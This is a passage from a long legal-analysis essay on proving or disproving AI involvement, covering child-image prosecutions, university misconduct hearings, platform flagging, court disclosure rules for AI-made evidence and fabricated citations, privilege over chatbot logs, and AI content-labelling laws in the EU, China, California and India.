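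Congress responded in 2003 with a wider defence and a narrower definition, which covers computer-made images "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor. Defendants, including those charged with possession, can now avoid conviction by proving that no actual minor was used. This addresses the Court's objection about the defence's coverage but not its objection about evidence, because a person who downloaded a file still does not know how somebody else made it.

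In prosecutions over sexual images of real children, the accused rather than the accuser benefits if AI may have been involved. The prosecutor must prove that the child exists, and therefore that AI did not simply invent the picture. Federal appeals courts made this burden manageable soon after *Ashcroft*. In *United States v. Kimler* (2003), the Tenth Circuit held that prosecutors need not always call an expert or identify the child, because jurors could still tell real images from virtual ones by looking. Several other circuits agreed.

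That was reasonable to believe in 2003 but is much less so now. Viewers of the DF26 clips took nearly half of the fakes for real, and they were only about 1.6 times as likely to judge a clip real when it was real as when it was fake. If proof beyond reasonable doubt means 95% certainty, a juror relying on that impression alone would have to be about 92% sure the clip was real before watching it. Viewers may do better or worse with other material, but the courts' confidence needs new evidence to support it.

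In many of these cases, prosecutors have better evidence than how an image looks. An investigator may have met the child, police databases hold files of known victims, and a picture circulating in 2015 did not come from a modern image generator. Justice Thomas wrote in *Ashcroft* that the government could not name one defendant who had been acquitted by claiming the images were computer-made. He left open whether the law should change if that became common.

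Prosecutors can also use federal obscenity law, which criminalises obscene depictions of minors even if the child does not exist. In June 2026 a jury in Springfield, Missouri deliberated for about 50 minutes before convicting a man of receiving child pornography and using AI to produce obscene material, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). The evidence included edited photographs and his search history, all from his own computer. But in 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin held in *United States v. Anderegg* that the Constitution protects the private possession at home of obscene images that involve no real child. If a person is charged only with possession, the case may therefore still depend on whether prosecutors can prove that a child is real.

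Under the Protection of Children Act 1978, English prosecutors do not have to prove whether an indecent image of a child is a real photograph or AI-generated, because since 1994 the Act's offences have also covered "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. European human rights law is also more tolerant of reversed burdens than American law. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights accepted presumptions against an accused within reasonable limits that take account of what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence. A presumption that the accused cannot in practice rebut would be hard to keep within those limits.

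### University hearings

Universities in England and Wales normally decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, which is equivalent to the preponderance standard. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews students' complaints, advises in its framework on disciplinary procedures that the university must prove the allegation and that the student should not have to disprove it. American universities set their own standards, and many use the preponderance, while some require clear and convincing evidence.

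A university's practice can differ sharply from its written rule on the burden of proof. In October 2025 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university had asked some students for handwritten notes and internet search histories to show that they had not used AI, and withheld results while it investigated. A student who cannot graduate until she clears her name in effect bears the burden of proof. About a quarter of the referrals were dismissed. The university said the figures were overstated, but it had already stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

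The burden reverses a second time if the student goes to court, because the judge reviews the university's decision rather than deciding who wrote the essay. In New York, a student challenging a private university has to show that it departed substantially from its own rules or reached a decision without a rational basis. The OIA likewise considers whether the university followed its procedures and whether its decision was reasonable. An evenly balanced case should end in the student's favour before the university's panel, but if the panel gets it wrong, the student has to show that no reasonable panel could have reached the same decision.

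Students can still win court challenges to findings of AI use, as in *Newby v. Adelphi University*. Adelphi had relied on a Turnitin report to find that a first-year student used AI to write a history essay. In early 2026 a New York judge held that the finding had no valid basis and ordered the university to clear his record. The judge did not need to decide whether Turnitin's software works to reach that result.

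The detector played a smaller part in *Harris v. Adams* (2024), a case about a Massachusetts high school, where evidence that anybody could understand decided the school's inquiry. After Turnitin flagged a history project, the teacher checked the document's revision history, which showed large pasted passages and about 52 minutes of work, when classmates had spent seven to nine hours. The project also cited books that did not exist. The federal judge refused the parents' request for an order against the school and thought the officials had the stronger case on the facts.

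The OIA has taken much the same approach in its published decisions on AI. These have depended largely on whether the panel told the student why it suspected AI, considered the student's account, and avoided giving a detector score too much weight. Turnitin tells universities not to use the score as the only ground for punishing a student, which leaves room to use it alongside other evidence.

In the English system, the OIA cannot review academic judgment, such as a marker's view that an essay deserves 58. In *R (Mustafa) v. Office of the Independent Adjudicator* (2013), the High Court thought that deciding whether work is plagiarised often, but not always, requires such judgment. An accusation of AI use seems less likely to require it. A historian may be needed to judge whether the analysis is too sophisticated for a second-year student, but whether software produced it is an ordinary question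 of fact. If a university could describe its suspicion as academic judgment, it would escape review in the cases where its evidence was weakest.

### Posts that platforms wrongly flag

Platforms make the same accusation far more often and with less at stake. In one of the model AI cases the Beijing Internet Court published in September 2025, a platform's software classified a user's short text post as AI-generated and unlabelled. The platform hid the post and temporarily barred the user from posting. The user appealed to the platform, lost, and sued.

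The court accepted that a platform may use an algorithm to look for AI content. But it held that the platform had to support and explain its conclusion, and found that it had done neither adequately. The court also refused to hold the absence of drafts against the user, because people write short posts on the spot without keeping drafts. It ordered the platform to cancel the penalty and delete its record. The decision closely follows the argument from access to evidence, since only the platform knew how its software had classified the post.

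The ruling does not require platforms to hold a hearing before they act, which would be impossible at their scale. Even a detector with a false positive rate of 0.15% would wrongly flag 15,000 posts a day on a platform that checks 10 million human-written posts daily. In practice, the burden of proof matters most when a user complains about such a mistake. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms that restrict content to give reasons, including the facts they relied on and any use of automated tools. Larger platforms must also have qualified staff supervise the handling of complaints, which cannot be fully automated. These duties require the platform, as the accuser, to produce its evidence, but they do not specify a standard of proof.

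False accusations can come from misread metadata as well as from detectors. In 2024 Meta labelled genuine photographs "Made with AI" when their metadata showed that the photographer had used an editing tool with AI features. After photographers complained, Meta changed the wording to "AI info". The metadata was accurate, so better detection would not have helped. Meta had in effect treated proof that AI was used on the file as proof that AI made the picture. A platform should be sure that its own evidence supports its accusation before it shifts any burden to its users.

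### Whether the accuser's burden makes AI use unpunishable

Critics can fairly object that requiring the accuser to prove AI use protects cheats. A student who runs a chatbot's essay through a humanizer may leave no trace for a detector to find, and she can choose not to keep drafts. If the university has to prove its case, it catches only careless students, and careful ones learn that they can ignore the ban. This harms honest students, who compete for grades with people who did not do the work.

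The objection is right about careful cheats, but reversing the burden of proof would not catch them either. Suppose 300 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, and half of those 300 students use a humanizer that cuts the detection rate from 95% to 4%. The detector would flag about 149 of the AI-written essays and miss 151. It would also flag 7 of the 700 honest ones. Making flagged students prove their innocence would affect 156 people, 7 of them honest, but not the 151 successful cheats, who would not be accused. To reach those students, the university would have to demand proof from all 1,000.

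For students the detector does flag, the accuser's burden is less of an obstacle than the objection implies. On these figures, 95% of them used AI, and the university can usually add other evidence, such as a large paste in the revision history or an invented reference. Some of that evidence makes it unnecessary to prove AI use. A student who cites a nonexistent book has broken an ordinary academic rule whether the student or a chatbot made it up, just as Kramer was fined for disguising his caller number regardless of who supplied the voice.

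The remaining option is to demand proof from everybody, which universities can do and prosecutors cannot. A university should have to prove an allegation of misconduct, but students normally have to show that they have learned the material to earn a mark. A course can therefore require every student to write in a document that records its history, or to answer questions about the essay, without accusing anyone. A student who fails to do so has not shown what the course requires and can sit another assessment, with no finding of dishonesty on her record.

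Version history is the easier of the two methods to use, because common word processors save it automatically. Institutions have to announce the requirement in advance, because a student who learns of it only after an accusation may have drafted on paper or on a borrowed laptop. Version history also shows only the work done at the keyboard, so a student can still cheat by retyping a chatbot's answer, although that is slower and less attractive. The teacher in *Harris* found the history useful because the student had apparently not expected anyone to check it.

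An oral examination is harder to fake, because it tests whether the student understands what she submitted. Its value as evidence of misconduct depends on how often honest students do badly. Suppose that 60% of students who submitted AI text cannot explain it, and that 10% of honest students cannot explain their own work because they are nervous or wrote it months ago. Failing the examination then has a likelihood ratio of six. If a student has a 49% probability of AI use after being flagged, failing raises it to about 85% and passing lowers it to about 30%. If the university has to show that AI use is more likely than not, failing would meet that burden and passing would clear the student.

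However, detector results and oral examinations may be unreliable for the same students. A student working in her second language might write predictable prose that some detectors flag and also struggle to defend it aloud. Multiplying the likelihood ratios would then overstate the case against her. An examiner can reduce the problem by allowing notes and asking about choices, such as why she left out a source. A student who used a chatbot and then studied its answer carefully will pass, which may matter little if the course aims to assess understanding.

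The cost of staff time limits how widely universities can use oral examinations. If two members of staff spent half an hour with each student, examining the 156 flagged students would take 156 staff hours, and examining all 1,000 would take 1,000. Panos Ipeirotis, a professor at New York University, reported in late 2025 that an AI voice agent had examined 36 of his students for about $15 in total. If that works at scale, a university can afford to question everybody and will need to accuse far fewer of them. A person should still conduct any examination that could lead to a misconduct finding, because an accused student needs someone who can recognise a misunderstanding and someone accountable for the decision.

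Platforms and criminal courts can adopt only part of this solution. People do not have to show how they wrote a comment before posting it, and a state cannot convict citizens for failing to keep drafts. Platforms can match the consequence to the strength of their evidence, for instance by first attaching a label that the user can contest, before removing a post or stopping a payment. Prosecutors can concentrate on cases in which evidence from a seized device or an accomplice shows how the defendant made the fake. Some people who used AI will go unpunished because nobody can prove it.

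## Duties to disclose AI in evidence and court filings

A duty to disclose deals with the difficulty of proving AI involvement by requiring the person who knows whether AI was used to say so before anyone asks. Otherwise, a litigant who suspects that a chatbot wrote the other side's expert report has to raise the issue, pay for an investigation and persuade the judge. When the expert must disclose this, the litigant can spend that money checking whether the report is right. If the expert doesn't disclose it and the truth comes out later, the court can punish the omission even if the report contains no mistakes.

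How much anyone can infer from a missing disclosure depends on how many filers comply with the duty to disclose. Suppose that 40 of 100 filings used AI. If 80% of those filers declare it, 68 filings contain no disclosure, and 8 of them (12%) used AI. If only 5% declare it, 98 filings contain no disclosure, and 38 of them (39%) used AI, which is almost the same as the 40% a judge would have assumed before reading any of them. A disclosure duty therefore needs a penalty that filers expect to face if they break it. Otherwise, the opponent still has to discover the AI use without help from the filer.

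### Evidence openly made with AI

*Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over a family trust, was an early decision imposing a duty on lawyers to disclose AI in evidence. The trust owned a rental property in the Bahamas, and an expert calculated how much more it would have earned by selling the property and investing the money. He had used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to check his figures, but he could not recall what he had typed or say which sources it had used. Judge Jonathan Schopf put a similar investment question to Copilot on three court computers and got three answers, ranging from about $948,000 to a little over $951,000. They differed by only about 0.3%, but a spreadsheet would have given the same figure every time.

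Judge Schopf held that lawyers have an affirmative duty to disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, and that the court should then hold a hearing on whether specialists generally accept the method. The duty did not decide the case, because he also rejected the expert's figures for reasons unrelated to the expert's use of Copilot. His ruling does not bind other judges because it came from a trial court.

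In *State v. Puloka*, the defence disclosed that it had used AI to enhance a video, which let the prosecution attack the video effectively. The prosecution's analyst found that the enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, so the software must have supplied nearly all of them. The judge objected that the software used opaque methods to show what the model "thinks" should be there, and excluded the video under the general acceptance test. The *Weber* court applied the same test, and the AI evidence failed it there too, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025). In *Puloka* the test worked against the accused, who had to prove that the method was reliable although he needed only a reasonable doubt to be acquitted.

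Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to be reliable, but it clearly covers an AI result only when an expert relies on it. Suppose a shop sues a man for theft, and a security guard testifies that the shop's facial recognition program matched the man to the camera footage. The guard only ran the program, so the man's lawyer has nobody to question about how often it is wrong.

Draft Rule 707 would close this gap. The version the committee preferred in May 2026, included in Furman's report, would apply when a party offers AI output without an expert and Rule 702 would have governed the same conclusion from a human witness. The party would have to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the output helps the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. An undecided judge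 would therefore have to exclude the output.

The redraft adds two requirements to the version published in 2025. The proponent must "ordinarily" call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, though in exceptional circumstances the court may accept other proof, such as validation tests showing a low error rate. The proponent must also give reasonable notice or the evidence is inadmissible, a penalty that the duty to disclose lacked in *Weber*.

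Under an accompanying note, a judge should consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, and whether independent evaluators had access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the proponent will usually fail unless an expert can show how developers trained it and that studies found few errors. These questions would also apply to AI detectors. A university that defended a student's lawsuit with a printout from a text detector would normally need an expert, and if the student wrote in a second language, the expert would have to show that the detector works on such writing.

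### Why the committee held Rule 707 back

The law firm Proskauer reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the first version, with the Justice Department dissenting. The committee then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. The department argued that Rule 702 already covers AI output and that the new rule addressed a speculative need. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that a rule on "machine-generated" evidence would impose stricter requirements on location data and security footage that courts routinely admit. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association answered that parties, especially in criminal cases, were already presenting AI output without experts.

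The redraft partly addresses the trial lawyers' objection because it covers only AI, but it defines AI as any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for human-defined objectives. That could include a navigation app's estimate of a driver's arrival time. Some commenters had also warned that the cost of technical experts would favour wealthy litigants, and the redraft adds to this problem by asking for an expert in nearly every case. Prosecutors will often bear this cost and can afford it, but a tenant who wants to use an AI analysis of her landlord's accounts may be unable to pay for an expert.

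The changes were so large that the committee would have had to publish the rule for comment again. Instead, at Judge Dever's suggestion, it postponed the draft to the same autumn meeting as Rule 901(c). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

The draft would not have changed the best-known cases even if their courts had adopted it, so the wait matters less than the attention given to the draft suggests. *Weber* and *Puloka* both involved expert witnesses, so the ordinary rules for experts applied. The AI video in *State v. Horcasitas* was shown at a sentencing, where the federal rules of evidence do not apply.

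The draft also does not specify who must prove that an item is a product of AI when its proponent denies it. The sentence the committee wants to add to Rule 104(a) would generally require the proponent to prove preliminary facts. Read literally, this could require the proponent to prove that no AI was involved, but a judge would more likely expect the opponent to produce some evidence of AI use first. Draft Rule 901(c) settles this for suspected fakes, but not for a genuine accounting report whose author denies using a chatbot.

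### A disclosed video that still misled

The *Horcasitas* video disclosed its use of AI at the start, when the figure of Christopher Pelkey explained that it was a version of him "recreated through AI" (Bot Mutiny, *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence*, 2026). On appeal, the state and the victim's family argued that the video was clearly his sister's work (Mealey's, *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal*, 2026). The sentencing judge knew the video's origin and still responded, "I loved that AI." He called the forgiveness in it genuine and imposed 10.5 years, although the prosecution had asked for 9 and the defence for 7.

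The appeals court held that "no disclaimer could cure that error". The state had argued that the video was reliable because the sister was close to her brother and believed he would have said those words. The judges disagreed, noting that the AI figure had called the video a true representation of the brother, which undercuts the opening disclaimer. The sister could lawfully read the same words herself, and she told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she was prepared to do so at the new hearing. Disclosure corrected any mistake about who made the video, but the lower-court judge still treated a relative's guess as evidence of what the dead man thought.

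Advance notice would have helped more than the disclaimer did. Horcasitas's lawyer told KVIA that the defence had no warning that the statement would use AI, and he did not object when the family played it. In Arizona, a defendant who did not object has to show on appeal that the error was fundamental and that it harmed him. If he did object, the state has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the error was harmless. Horcasitas met his burden because the judge had praised the video aloud. If the judge had been equally moved but said nothing, Horcasitas would have had almost no evidence.

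### What filers have to declare

Lawyers also use AI to write the arguments that they file, and courts disagree about what to make them declare.

| Court or body | Who must declare | What they must declare |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Court of Canada, since December 2023 | Anyone filing a document prepared for the case that contains AI-generated content | That AI generated content in the document |
| Ontario civil courts, since December 2024 | The lawyer or party who signs a written argument | That they are satisfied every authority cited is authentic |
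| Supreme Court of New South Wales, since February 2025 | Witnesses who give written evidence | That generative AI did not generate its content |
| Supreme Court of New South Wales, since February 2025 | Authors who used generative AI in preparing written submissions | That the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant |
| Judge Brantley Starr, Texas, 2023 order | Every lawyer or self-represented litigant | Either that generative AI drafted nothing, or that a person would check whatever it drafted |
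| Northern District of Texas, local rule | Anyone filing a brief prepared with generative AI | That fact, on the first page |
| Fifth Circuit (federal appeals court) | Nobody | Nothing: it dropped its proposed certificate in June 2024 |
| Civil Justice Council, England and Wales, 2026 proposals | Lawyers preparing witness statements for trial, and expert witnesses | For statements, that AI did not generate or reword the evidence; for expert reports, any use beyond administrative tasks |

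The Canadian Federal Court's disclosure rule depends on how the text was produced, so the court has to define how much AI use counts. Since May 2024, a filer need not declare AI use if the AI only suggested changes or criticised a draft and a person then made the changes. A lawyer who pastes in a paragraph rewritten by AI must therefore declare it, but she might argue that she need not if she retypes it. In *Hussein v. Canada* (2025), the court had to issue four directions before an immigration lawyer admitted relying on an AI research tool that had invented cases. The court accepted that AI was a legitimate tool but objected that the lawyer had not declared its use, which was a clear breach that the court could punish.

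Ontario's rule concerns whether the cited authorities are real, which anyone can check. An authority is presumed authentic, absent evidence to the contrary, if it appears on a government or court website, on the free database CanLII, or with a commercial publisher of court decisions. A lawyer can therefore meet the duty by looking up each case, however she found it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that a court in the American South adopted a similar rule in 2026, under which filers verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

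The Fifth Circuit proposed making lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked the result. The court dropped the proposal after public comment, reminding lawyers that they already had a duty to check their filings and that "I used AI" would not excuse a breach. Even without that requirement, the court still fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) over a brief containing invented quotations, and indicated that she might have received a lesser penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

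Written evidence is different because no database records what a witness remembers. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), drawing on a Guardian report, describes an assault case that the Court of Appeal in England considered in 2026. A police officer had given Copilot the transcript of a mother's interviews and asked it for "the most tear-jerking" victim personal statement, in order to obtain the highest sentence. The judges said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, but they refused to let the offender challenge his four-year term.

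A defence lawyer who read only the finished statement would have had no public source to compare it with. New South Wales's rule would have required the witness to state that AI had not generated the content, and she would have been lying to the court if she knew otherwise. A witness knows how her statement was produced, so the rule avoids the usual difficulty of proving a negative. The English proposals follow the same reasoning and would require declarations about evidence, but not about legal arguments for which a named lawyer takes professional responsibility.

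### What a fabricated citation proves

Courts rarely need a detector to find unverified AI text in a legal argument, because chatbots sometimes invent cases and a judge can look up the citations. If the cited volume and page contain a different case, and no database lists the one cited, the citation is false. This check works because law reports are public and nearly complete. It works less well for unpublished decisions, which a database may lack.

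The judge then orders counsel to produce the case or explain where it came from. This puts the burden of production on the person best able to meet it, since a lawyer who has read a decision can find it again in minutes. Lawyers who cannot produce the decision usually admit using AI.

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) made this sequence famous. A passenger sued the airline over an injury, and its lawyers could not find several cases that his lawyers had cited. When Judge Kevin Castel ordered copies, the passenger's lawyers filed purported excerpts, which ChatGPT had also made up. Castel found that they had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but faulted them for standing by the cases after the court had questioned them and for making misleading statements about what they had done.

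An invented case in a brief is strong evidence of AI involvement. Suppose that one in ten briefs drafted with AI and left unchecked contains an invented case, compared with one in 10,000 drafted without AI. The likelihood ratio is then 1,000. Even if only 5% of briefs were unchecked AI drafts and the rest were drafted without AI, the AI drafts would make up 98% of the briefs with invented cases. This indicates that AI produced the citation at some point, but not whether the person who signed the brief knew that.

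The signer may have got an invented case from a colleague, another lawyer's brief, a legal research tool or an AI answer displayed by a search engine. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior English prosecutor had cited an imaginary case in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI response to an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the extract in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

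### Lawyers who deny using AI

In *Ayinde v. Haringey* (2025), a barrister acting for a homeless man cited five cases that did not exist. The first judge ordered her and the solicitors to pay costs, but said he could not decide whether she had used AI. In a later witness statement to the Divisional Court, she denied using it. The court found that she had either invented the cases deliberately or used AI and denied it untruthfully. Either could be contempt of court, so the court did not need to decide which had happened. It chose not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior, and referred her to her regulator.

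The court's reasoning does not account for a lawyer who might sincerely deny using generative AI after copying a citation from an AI summary at the top of a search page. The prosecutor's case makes this more plausible than it seemed in 2025, although such a mistake would not excuse failing to read the decision.

The Nebraska Supreme Court took a simpler course in *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026. A lawyer in a criminal appeal admitted that two of her citations were fictitious and that she had not checked them well enough. She could not explain how they got there, but said nobody had used generative AI to write that section. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court removed the citations and the arguments based on them, and referred her for possible discipline, without determining where the citations came from. The court reiterated that lawyers must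 verify their authorities whether or not they use AI.

A company that tracks AI failures nevertheless listed *Smith* among 48 documented incidents and named generative AI as the system responsible. Damien Charlotin, the French lawyer who maintains the best-known list, is more careful. He states that he used his own judgment to include some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. His entry for an English immigration case from November 2025 lists the AI tool only as "Implied".

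Charlotin's database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 (eDiscovery Today, 2025) to 712 that December (Bloomberg Law, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). Charlotin has therefore added about five a day in 2026, though some may be older decisions. The barrister Matthew Lee counts 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the United Kingdom in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). These figures include only cases that a judge noticed and wrote about, so they are a poor guide to how often lawyers use AI without checking it.

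### Whether it matters that AI was used

Whether AI produced an invented citation usually does not matter. A lawyer who signs an American federal brief certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law, and citing a nonexistent case shows that she did not. The court can establish this breach by looking up the case. Requiring her to disclose AI use as well adds a breach that is harder to prove, without making the brief more accurate.

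A Delaware dispute over legal fees, *Leiske v. Kidd*, shows that a lawyer can admit to using AI and still leave errors in the corrected brief. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the defendants complained in January of invented quotations and false statements of law. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer acknowledged using generative AI without verifying the citations and filed a corrected brief. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

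This example also shows a limit of using citations to prove AI use. A database search immediately reveals that an invented case does not exist, but somebody has to read a real case to discover that it does not support the argument. As models improve and invented cases become rarer, more of the remaining errors may be misdescriptions of real cases. These are much weaker evidence of AI, because lawyers misdescribed cases long before chatbots existed. Courts can still punish them as failures to check. New South Wales's requirement of accuracy and relevance would cover them, but Ontario's certificate would not, because it concerns only whether authorities are authentic.

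AI use matters when a court chooses a penalty. Deliberately inventing a case is fraud on the court, while trusting a chatbot is usually carelessness, so proof of AI involvement can help an accused lawyer. Lawyers therefore have a reason to admit AI use, and even to claim it falsely, so judges have to treat such explanations with caution. In *Ko v. Li* (2025), an Ontario lawyer blamed a staff member for using ChatGPT, and later admitted that she had prepared the document herself.

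Penalties also vary for reasons unrelated to AI. In a 2026 insurance dispute, a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from representing his clients and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that the fictitious material appeared in three filings. A court can set a fair penalty based on repeated failures, lost time and dishonest answers, even if it never learns which program wrote the brief.

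### Prompts and chat logs

A chat log can settle a dispute about AI involvement, as the police officer's prompt did, but its owner may be able to withhold it if it was part of preparing for litigation. In American law, attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications between lawyer and client for the purpose of legal advice, and the work-product doctrine covers material prepared for litigation. The party claiming either protection must establish that it applies.

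On 10 February 2026, two federal courts reached opposite results on whether a litigant's exchanges with a chatbot are protected from disclosure. In *United States v. Heppner*, a businessman charged with fraud had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work out his defence and later sent the results to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied, because Claude is not a lawyer, its terms allowed Anthropic to pass data to others, including the government, and Heppner had acted without instructions from counsel. Rakoff left open whether the result would have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude.

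In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case in Michigan, the plaintiff represented herself and the company demanded records of her use of AI. The judge refused to order their disclosure, treating them as work product. He reasoned that a chatbot is a tool, not a person, and that a party loses work-product protection by disclosing material to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one.

The two rulings differ partly because of who was preparing the case. A self-represented litigant does a lawyer's work, so her notes to a chatbot resemble a lawyer's notes. As a result, a client who has a lawyer but consults a chatbot independently gets less protection than someone without a lawyer, and most such clients will not know this when they use the chatbot. The disagreement over confidentiality is harder to reconcile, because both people entered their thoughts into a commercial service whose terms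 they probably had not read.

In federal civil cases, a party who withholds a document as privileged must describe it well enough for the other side to assess the claim. A party who withholds an AI chat log therefore usually has to admit that it exists. The opponent then learns that AI was involved but not what it contributed, which may be the issue in dispute.

In *Morgan v. V2X*, decided in Colorado in March 2026, the judge protected a self-represented plaintiff's exchanges with an AI service but ordered him to name the service, because V2X needed to know where its confidential documents had gone. When the dispute is about AI involvement itself, courts could similarly require a party to identify the tool and the affected passages while keeping the prompts private.

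Expert witnesses have a weaker claim to privacy. Federal rules require a retained expert's report to include the facts or data the expert considered, and a chatbot's answer may well qualify. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a challenge to Minnesota's law on election deepfakes, an academic expert on misinformation admitted that GPT-4o had introduced nonexistent articles into his declaration. The judge excluded the declaration and suggested that lawyers may have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked the results. If lawyers must ask this, opposing parties can reasonably expect to be told the answer.

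A lawyer accused of inventing a case may want to disclose her chatbot log, because it could show that the chatbot supplied the citation and that she believed it. Disclosure would normally waive protection for that exchange, and perhaps for others on the same subject. If her other prompts discuss weaknesses in her client's position, defending herself this way could harm the client. He would have to agree before she waived any privilege that belonged to him.

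## Labelling laws and what a missing label proves

A lawyer who hides her use of AI has to answer to a judge, but most people who publish AI content never appear in court. Labelling laws extend the duty of disclosure to them, or to the companies whose software and platforms they use. These laws may require a label that people can see or hear, a machine-readable mark such as a watermark or signed metadata, or both.

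### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers, the companies that put generative AI systems on the market, must mark the output in machine-readable form and give people a way to detect the marks. Deployers, the businesses and professionals who use those systems, must visibly label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking, an extension that has just ended.

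AI content can lawfully circulate without a mark or label. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind courts, a person who makes a deepfake in a purely personal capacity need not label it, even when posting it on social media. A platform that merely hosts the deepfake is not a deployer, and the Commission only encourages it to preserve existing marks. The developer of an open-source model that is not itself a complete AI system has no duty to mark anything. Someone could therefore run such a model at home and post a realistic fake of a neighbour without anyone breaching Article 50, though doing so may well break other laws. Images and recordings made before 2 August 2026 do not need marks either.

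Companies can show that they comply by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), drawn up with the Commission's support. Signatories generally put both signed metadata and an invisible watermark in images, audio and video. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). Signatories must also offer a detection tool, normally for free. They may restrict the text detector to verified experts, including universities, because text watermarks are less reliable.

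The tool must let users download a signed result containing a fingerprint of the tested file and the time of the test, so a university could prove which essay it had checked. A result that shows no mark is much less useful, because each company's tool looks for that company's own marks. The news industry's technical standards body, IPTC (2026), notes that people checking a file must currently query each system in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together.

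Signing the code also reduces how much a company has to explain. According to the European Commission, signatories can rely on the code's measures, while other companies "will have to demonstrate" that theirs are adequate. Under the guidelines, non-signatories are expected to compare their own measures with the code's and to answer more requests for information. Signing therefore works like a weak presumption of compliance, but it is not conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the law. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed (European Commission, 2026).

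A regulator still has to find a breach before it can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Breaches by providers should be easy to find, because an official can generate 100 images and look for the marks. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises many of the largest providers, can also demand access to their systems and order them to keep data.

Breaches by deployers are harder to prove. Suppose an advertising agency publishes an unlabelled video of a celebrity and says it hired a lookalike. If the agency has stripped the marks, the regulator has to prove by other means that AI was involved. One provision of the EU's Digital Services Act avoids this difficulty because it covers realistic fakes whatever tool made them. It lists prominent marking of such fakes among the measures that very large platforms may take to reduce risks.

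### China, California and India

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services must put a label in a file's metadata and, for content that could mislead the public, add one that people can see or hear. Users who post AI content have to declare it. Platforms then check each file and give viewers one of three notices:

- **Confirmed:** the metadata contains an AI label, so the notice states that the content is AI-generated.
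- **Possible:** the metadata contains no label but the user has declared AI use, so the notice states that the content may be AI-generated.
- **Suspected:** there is neither a metadata label nor a declaration, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, so the notice states that the content is suspected of being AI-generated.

A user's admission of AI use counts for less than metadata, which is odd because people who admit using AI usually know whether they did, and free software can edit ordinary metadata. The European code makes such forgery harder by requiring companies to sign their metadata.

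The third category, "suspected", is useful because it lets a platform express doubt without punishing anyone. Such a notice would have been milder than the penalty in the Beijing Internet Court case, but it would still have been unfair if the platform had no good reason for it.

Chinese users can also ask an AI service for a file without a visible label. The service must first explain that the user is responsible for labelling it, and must keep a record of the request for at least six months. During that time, an investigator can use the record to find out who received the unlabelled file, which is better evidence than an AI detector's estimate.

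California's AI Transparency Act covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users, but only for images, video and audio, so it does not help a university determine whether a student used AI to write an essay. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation. They must also offer a free public tool that checks whether their own system made or altered an item. A 2025 amendment set the start date at 2 August 2026. It also requires large platforms to show users any provenance data from 2027, and makers of new cameras and phones to offer signed records from 2028. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers can sue for $5,000 per violation and, as plaintiffs, must prove the violation.

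Since 20 February 2026, India has required large social media platforms to ask users whether their images, audio or video are synthetic, use technical measures to verify the answers, and label anything the user or the check confirms as synthetic. A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic content can lose its legal immunity for what users post.

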